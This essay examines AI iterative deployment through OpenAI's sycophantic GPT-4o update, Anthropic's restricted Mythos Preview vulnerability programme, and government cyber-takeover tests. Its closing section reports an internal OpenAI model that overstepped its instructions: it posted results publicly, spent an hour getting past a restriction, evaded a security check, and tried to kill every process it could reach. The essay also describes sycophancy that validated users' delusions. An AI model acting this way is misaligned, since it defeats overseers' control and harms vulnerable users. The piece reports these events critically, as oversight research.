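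OpenAI's post gives Brundage's critics some support, because it also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of shipping until someone proves danger. But other readers shared his unease. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. GPT-3 was not a small change from GPT-2, and OpenAI found hundreds of actors misusing it after finding almost no misuse of GPT-2 in nine months, though part of the difference is that it could now see them.

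In April 2025, a month after the dispute, OpenAI revised its rules for severe risks, which had covered persuasion by AI. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation, the danger that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2, as a critical risk. Five years of fairly mild misuse gave OpenAI some grounds for the change, but that experience came from weaker models than the ones the new rules would govern. For this danger, at least, the burden of proof moved the way Brundage had feared, since the rules no longer require OpenAI to have safeguards against it before a release.

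## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, ten days after the company took persuasion out of its rules for severe risks. The update made ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week, flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model tailors its responses to look good to the people who judge them, without making the responses any better.

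OpenAI published a short account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days, and a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025) found the first thin but compared the second to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

### What changed in training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models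 should behave. Giving one signal more weight reduces the influence of the others.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is about to leave his job and put his savings into a friend's restaurant. One answer asks how long he could live without a salary, and another praises his courage. He may well give the praise a thumbs-up, and his rating will stay the same if the restaurant closes a year later.

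Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI found that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI had first given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### What the testers noticed

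Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation. It also ran safety tests, which mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it felt to use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of people who still had the old one.

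The automated tests of behaviour looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new version, but none of these checks measured sycophancy. This is surprising, because the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance and models' tendency to mirror their users, but it had not yet turned their work into tests that a model had to pass.

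Some of the expert testers had doubts. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprinted New York Times investigation, staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, but the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off.

The sources disagree about how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the Times investigation, reports that the team found HH too sycophantic and that managers approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. Employees who speak months later may remember their doubts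 as stronger than they were, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting them as vague. In both accounts, OpenAI put good metrics ahead of its experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Five days from release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early signs over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

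This is by far the fastest complete repair among the cases so far. Nobody had to install anything, whereas the Blaster worm was still infecting new machines a year after Microsoft had patched the flaw. But OpenAI removed only what the update had added, much as a quick patch leaves the structural fix for later. The March version it restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some people's delusions before the update made the pattern much worse.

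OpenAI did learn some things from the release. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI also realised how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. It concluded that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

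The case still gives weaker support to iterative deployment than OpenAI's conclusion implies. The A/B test was also a form of real use, and its results were misleading because it measured whether people liked the model, when the danger was that they would like it too much. The best warning came from staff who talked to the model before the release. They could not say how serious the problem was, but OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few weeks to find out, or tested it in a simulated deployment on realistic conversations. Waiting would have done little harm, since users already had a working version.

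The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Real use had therefore shown part of the failure a month before the update, but OpenAI did not apply the lesson to its tests in time.

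Those emails also show why it is hard to learn about this kind of failure from users. A shop owner whose customer records leak wants the leak fixed as soon as he hears of it, but someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a cosmic secret to him may press thumbs-up. The people who complained in April found the flattery absurd, so they were probably not the ones it endangered most.

### Tests for the next model

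After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. It also admitted that it had failed to announce the update, which it had expected to be subtle, and promised to describe even small changes and their known limitations.

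OpenAI took longer to broaden its safety tests. On 27 October 2025, six months after the update, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach.

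OpenAI also estimated how many users showed signs of crisis. The table multiplies its percentages by the 800 million weekly users that Altman had reported that month. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* did the same calculation for the first row. The last two columns show the share of acceptable answers in OpenAI's automated tests of difficult conversations.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Earlier GPT-5 | October GPT-5 |
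|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The numbers of people are rough. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the estimates, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find most of the real cases. If its detector wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would make up more than two-thirds of the 0.07% in the first row. The detector also misses some people, which lowers the estimates. The same person can appear in more than one row. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because any population of 800 million includes many people in crisis.

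The gains in the last two columns probably exaggerate the progress. As OpenAI explained in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, it built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject, and agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the ratings. The reduction is still substantial, and it supports the claim that lessons from one system can make the next one safer. The improvement took OpenAI half a year, during which hundreds of millions of people kept using the product.

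### The lawsuits

Some people who say ChatGPT harmed them have sued. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted a request to coordinate twelve suits from across the state. OpenAI supported the request, while two of the plaintiffs opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested coordination had filed seven of the suits, including four by families on behalf of relatives who had died.

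The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT is a defective product, that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing, and that it failed to warn people of the risks. They say several features encouraged dependence: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, constant availability, and sycophancy. *Case Update*, by the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups behind the suits, describes them as arising from GPT-4o. The suits concern the model's whole design, so a court could find for the plaintiffs without blaming the April update, which was in use for less than a week.

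The coordinated cases have moved slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August that the judge had just approved the lawyers who would lead them, and that Microsoft was also a defendant. A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that the judge had refused to dismiss or pause it.

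State governments have since sued OpenAI too. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits in their own state courts. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulates users to build dependence, and accuse it of rushing releases without enough testing. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits the same day. By then there were dozens, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

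OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that "no system can be perfect". It wants the states to work on rules for the whole industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports OpenAI's figures, which show that teenagers spend on average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and mostly use it for learning, information or productivity. The suits are about the few people who use it for hours when they are unwell, and an average reveals little about them.

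The plaintiffs still have to prove their claims, including the difficult one that a conversation with a chatbot led to a death. If they succeed, AI developers will bear more of the cost of their failures than Microsoft did after Code Red and Blaster, which would make it more expensive to release first and repair later.

### The comparison with a drug trial

Iterative deployment had met an ethical objection well before this update. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, raised it in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He imagined a drug company that knows its product has safety problems. The company announces that it believes in gradual iterative deployment and wants people to start taking the drug now, to get a feel for the world as such drugs improve. Nobody would take this seriously from a drug company, which must first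 run trials with volunteers who know and accept the risks. Mizrahi wanted AI companies to bear the burden of proof too, and to run controlled experiments on informed volunteers before releasing their products to the public.

The April update fits his description in several ways. OpenAI changed the behaviour of a product that people relied on for personal advice, without announcing the change first, and learned its effects afterwards. Its A/B test had a comparison group, as a drug trial does, but it measured approval and repeat use. A company that judged a new painkiller by how much patients liked it and how often they asked for more could easily approve an addictive one.

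Consent is harder to get than in a clinical trial because some of the people at risk never use the product. Whatever part ChatGPT played in the death of the woman killed by her son, asking every user for consent would not have protected her, though a safety test before release might have.

One reply is that medicine also learns from use. Mizrahi himself mentions the fourth-phase trials that follow a drug's approval, in which researchers look for long-term effects in larger populations. But these trials take place after earlier ones have shown the drug to be reasonably safe, so this reply justifies monitoring models after release, but not releasing them without proof of safety.

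Another reply, that some failures appear only at scale, is stronger. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 3,000 volunteers would include about two of them. To have a good chance of detecting an update that doubled the rate, a company would need roughly 34,000 people in each group, and more in practice because of false alarms. Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical, since people developing delusions seldom sign up to test software.

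Yet 34,000 people are a tiny part of ChatGPT's audience. In April 2025, 1% of its weekly users was 5 million people, so OpenAI could have looked for rare harms in a staged release, provided that it measured distress as well as satisfaction. The argument from scale supports a large, closely watched trial much better than it supports updating everyone within two days. Finding the flattery did not even require scale, since a few testers had already noticed that something was wrong.

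AI differs from drugs in ways that favour OpenAI. It could withdraw the update from everyone in about a day, whereas a patient cannot undo taking a pill. Most conversations with a chatbot are harmless, and requiring full clinical trials for every update would also slow down repairs, such as the October update that improved the handling of distress. A sensible rule might therefore require more proof for changes that affect how a model treats vulnerable people than for changes to how it formats tables, although OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

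### Less time for testing

Critics also argue that OpenAI's real reason for releasing early is commercial. Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One person involved in testing OpenAI's next model, o3, said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

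By contrast, testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. They found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a test lasting a few days might have missed them. The article also cites a 2024 report that OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run the tests.

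OpenAI answered that it had automated some of its tests and could run them faster. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it added that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, so its tests have to keep up, and that experts still do deeper studies. This is a fair answer for dangers that already have tests, but not for those that don't, such as sycophancy in April 2025. More time would have helped with sycophancy only if OpenAI had used it to follow up the testers' doubts.

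The update provides mixed evidence about motive. A company might reward answers that users like because it wants to be useful or because it wants to grow, and the two aims usually favor the same choice. They conflicted when the A/B test and the expert testers disagreed, and OpenAI chose the version that brought people back more often. More than 40 current and former employees spoke to the New York Times for its investigation, and Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes its finding that the company "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". That finding describes a failure to look closely enough, which is a less serious charge than knowing about the harm and accepting it.

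### The competitor clause

OpenAI's revised rules of April 2025 let it adjust its requirements after a rival's risky release, and this clause drew the same suspicion. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, called it a "race to the bottom", and the AI critic Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, found it useful that companies publish their thinking but worried that they drop risks from their rules just as AI systems come close to posing them.

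OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A reasonable argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, holding back a similar one prevents less harm and leaves the market to the less careful company.

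The conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't prevent one. If every developer promised to stay somewhat safer than the worst, one reckless company could still lead the rest to lower their standards to just above its own. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

The clause had no direct part in the sycophancy episode, because the rules would not have stopped the update even without it. OpenAI tracks a danger under them only if the harm would be severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, among other criteria, whereas flattery harms people gradually and one at a time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new rules no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, but those tests are for dangers such as help with weapons. A criticism by Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere,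 was closer to the problem. Nine days before OpenAI finished releasing the update, she criticised the decision to downgrade persuasion, which she said could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children.

OpenAI therefore puts safeguards first for catastrophes and handles most smaller harms by learning from use. This makes sense for harms that a company can undo. It is much harder to defend for a user's suicide, which nobody can undo but which falls far below the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's rules count as severe.

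In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described these rules as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), by August it was rewriting them because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. That month it also slowed its work on Astra, which is hard to explain by competitive pressure alone.

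## Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The company had concluded that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a tool as good. This was a staged release that widened access by user group, and a safeguards-first policy for everyone outside the chosen group.

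Users of the early internet learned how much a flaw mattered when someone attacked them, and Microsoft paused work on Windows only after Code Red and Nimda. Security researchers sometimes found a flaw before attackers did, as eEye did with the one Code Red exploited, but both sides searched with much the same skills and tools. Anthropic was trying to make defenders better able to find flaws than attackers were.

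### What Anthropic withheld

According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 7 April announcement, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an outsider crash any machine running the system. That flaw probably entered the code about a year into the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

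Developers had patched all three by the time of the announcement. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw, so that it can later prove what it knew in April without helping attackers now.

The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

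Anthropic said it wanted everyone to be able to use models this capable eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous output. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable model, where a failure would do less harm. So the company still relied on iterative deployment, but used it to improve the safeguards while keeping the dangerous capability out of the trial. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

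### From a finding to an installed patch

In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

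Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It gave more detail about these, and the numbers shrink at every step:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at six independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
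| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive everything at once. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and about 1% of all those the model had flagged.

The drop is steep because the model sped up only the first step, finding flaws. A security researcher then has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand the report and write a patch that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. Once the patch is released, everyone who uses the software has to install it, the step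 that had failed before Slammer.

Anthropic also attributed the low number partly to timing, since most of the customary 90 days before publication had not yet passed. It said the count was probably too low as well, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it conceded that the low number reflected a real problem, and that Anthropic was adding work to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem".

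Organisations that could repair their own code were much faster. Businesses using Claude Security, a product built on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave that figure for the company's own systems and reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an internal issue may be much smaller than a vulnerability in Linux. Still, the contrast suggests that repair is slow mainly where the people who find flaws and the people who must fix them work for different organisations, and nobody pays for the fixes.

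OpenAI's experience shows that money and staff do not remove every delay. *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people at the company used its latest models to find and fix flaws across more than 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Of the findings, 37% were duplicates, and the team could reproduce only 19.5% on a running system. Follow-up checks then found that some patches engineers had approved were not running on all the company's machines. Getting patches onto every machine is the last step of the learning loop, and it failed for a while even though one firm controlled every computer involved.

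### Whether outsiders can check the numbers

Bruce Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, dismissed the project as "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, found it weird that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and suspected something "fishy" in the data. He objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release details, which left everyone else to take its word.

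Anthropic had said, before Schneier wrote, that publishing the details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. People who find flaws have always had this reason to wait, and the hashes will eventually allow some checking. But withholding the details also means that outsiders cannot test the company's most impressive claims while those claims are influencing policy. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that, without the data, Schneier could not disprove the claims about Mythos either. Another thought the maintainers were simply overwhelmed.

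Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has since tried to check the project from public records. Anthropic keeps a ledger of the open-source flaws it has found. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 listed as fixed by early September. His next update, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months, for a total of 37,966, but recorded only 15 more fixes.

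The 90-day window doesn't explain the shortage of patches. It had run out by late August for everything Anthropic had reported by May, and far fewer patches had arrived than the company expected. A more likely explanation is that the ledger, which Anthropic updates rarely and in bulk, had fallen behind the repairs. Garrity traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed, and the figure of 629 patches came only four weeks after the ledger's 217. Even so, maintainers had confirmed patches for only about one in eight of the flaws in the November count.

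Schneier's suspicion about quality also has some support. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports and examined 34. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had nine left to assess. That is a far lower share of real flaws than the 90.6% in Anthropic's May figures, but those figures covered serious findings that professionals had checked, and curl is one project with an experienced maintainer.

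Meanwhile, the checking had moved to people like Stenberg. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had been able to review about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. Anthropic therefore offered maintainers a free scanner whose results they could sort through themselves. Maintainers join by choice, which is an improvement on unsolicited reports, but the volunteers now do work that Anthropic had found too slow to do with paid experts.

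Attackers had exploited only two of his 442 vulnerabilities, and Garrity also thought this undermined the account of danger Anthropic gave when it launched the project. It could equally mean that the project worked, because defenders may have patched the flaws before attackers could use them. Deciding between these explanations requires an estimate of what attackers would have found on their own.

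Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, which Garrity attributes to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. In Rescorla's model, publishing a flaw is worthwhile only if p, the chance that someone else will find it, is high enough. Duplicates make up about 22% of the findings that Anthropic has made public. If p were 0.22, publishing would be worthwhile if secret attacks did at least about three and a half times as much harm as the attacks that follow publication. If p were 0.5, secret attacks would only have to do equal harm. Some duplicates may be the same model reporting one flaw twice, so 22% is probably too high an estimate of p for now. But p should rise as more people search the same code with similar models, which strengthens the case for finding flaws early, provided someone repairs them.

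### How long the head start lasted

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. At least one already did, according to tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes puzzles in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It solved 73% of the expert puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The testers then put it inside a simulated company network and told it to take over the entire network, a 32-step job that they estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.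 So Schneier was wrong if he meant that Mythos Preview had no lead at all, although these tests measured attacks on small networks and not the search for flaws in large programs.

Claude Mythos Preview's lead was short. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in the institute's tests, and that the institute regards such skills as a by-product of general gains in programming and working independently. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute also thought the gains were not limited to one family of models. If that is right, withholding one model can delay the spread of these abilities only until someone else releases a good programming model.

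| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
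| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first two networks were weakly defended. In April the AI Security Institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it set out to build a harder test. That test, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Its designers planned it against likely threats and did not deliberately leave a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, and its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

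*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) gives three qualifications to the result. No security team was watching the network, an error in the setup gave the models a head start, and the testers had switched off the public version's safeguards. A company with alert staff would probably have noticed something in 15 hours. Many companies don't have such staff, and $168 is very little money for a criminal.

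Anthropic was the first to release a model of this class to the general public. According to the unofficial website mythos.one, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. The design of Fable 5 may explain the quick change. It passes high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic had to recognise which requests to divert rather than make the stronger model refuse every dangerous one. This is still difficult because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing.

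OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September, although it had placed the model at the Critical level for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by creating working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards, the public version refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

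Whether defenders had long enough depends on what ends the head start. If it ended when the public could use a comparable model with safeguards, it lasted about two months, and by late May maintainers had patched 75 serious flaws. OpenAI uses a later end point, defining the "defender's window" as the best models' lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to the AI Security Institute, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber skills in 2025, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. The institute warned that this does not predict how soon they will match Mythos Preview. A lag of 6 to 10 months from April 2026 would end the window between October 2026 and February 2027. In August Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best.

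By that estimate, the head start was probably long enough for companies such as Mozilla, which could search and patch their own products within weeks. It was too short for much open-source software, where more than 4,400 of the flaws Anthropic had identified still had no confirmed patch at the end of November. Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense when attackers can find the same flaws themselves, but maintainers who missed the 90-day deadline are unlikely to meet the new one without more help.

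### Who counts as a defender

Anthropic chose the first 50 organisations itself. In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also required them to meet its security standards. These are sensible criteria if access is scarce, because one repair in widely used software can protect millions of people.

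According to the same post, hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Two hundred partners are at most 0.2% of that number. A small hospital or town council outside the programme benefits when Microsoft or Cisco patches a product, provided it installs the patch. But many weaknesses come from how an organisation has set up its own systems, and suppliers' patches don't fix those. Brockman found such weaknesses when he asked a public OpenAI model to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it listed 13 issues, such as a missing setting that would have stopped people from forging email in his name, and it corrected them in about an hour. His example suggests that organisations outside the programmes can do a good deal to secure their systems with public models, if someone there thinks to use them this way.

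From the start, in its action plan of April 2026, OpenAI argued against restricting such models to a limited group of approved partners, as described in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). It wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted users more capable models that refuse fewer requests. TechInformed reported that OpenAI planned to extend it to federal, state and local governments and to smaller providers of critical infrastructure, the kind of organisation that Glasswing at first left out. OpenAI has since offered defenders $1 billion in credits through a related programme, *Daybreak*.

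The two companies differ less than this dispute suggests. Brockman wrote that OpenAI had also begun the year by releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. In October, Anthropic replaced its partnership with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Both companies still face the same trade-off, because each organisation they admit can repair more software but is also another place where an attacker might steal access or a dishonest employee might misuse it.

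They also decide for themselves whom to trust, and both sell the product they are giving away. Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once its free credits ran out, so defenders who come to depend on the model will become customers. That is a reason to want someone else to choose who gets access, though it doesn't make the companies' choices wrong. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over the work, but six months later the company was still running the programme. In the meantime, the US government showed it could overrule such choices when it issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October Anthropic was offering approved professionals a newer model from the same family, Mythos 5.1.

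## Failures inside the laboratories in 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered outsiders' computers while their developers or outside testers were still measuring what the models could do. Advocates of iterative deployment treat release as an AI system's first contact with the outside world, but these incidents showed that this was no longer true.

### A model that OpenAI's staff tried first

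By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods, and had used it to disprove a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access and monitored what happened. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the model misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed.

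In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as the public benchmark it was working on asked entrants to do. It spent an hour getting past a restriction that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and wrote openly that it was evading a security check. Many of its individual steps looked harmless, so a safeguard that approved one action at a time could miss their combined effect.

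OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. The company found that the model tended to forget its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. One miss was an attempt to shut down every process the model could reach on its machine, which failed because the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

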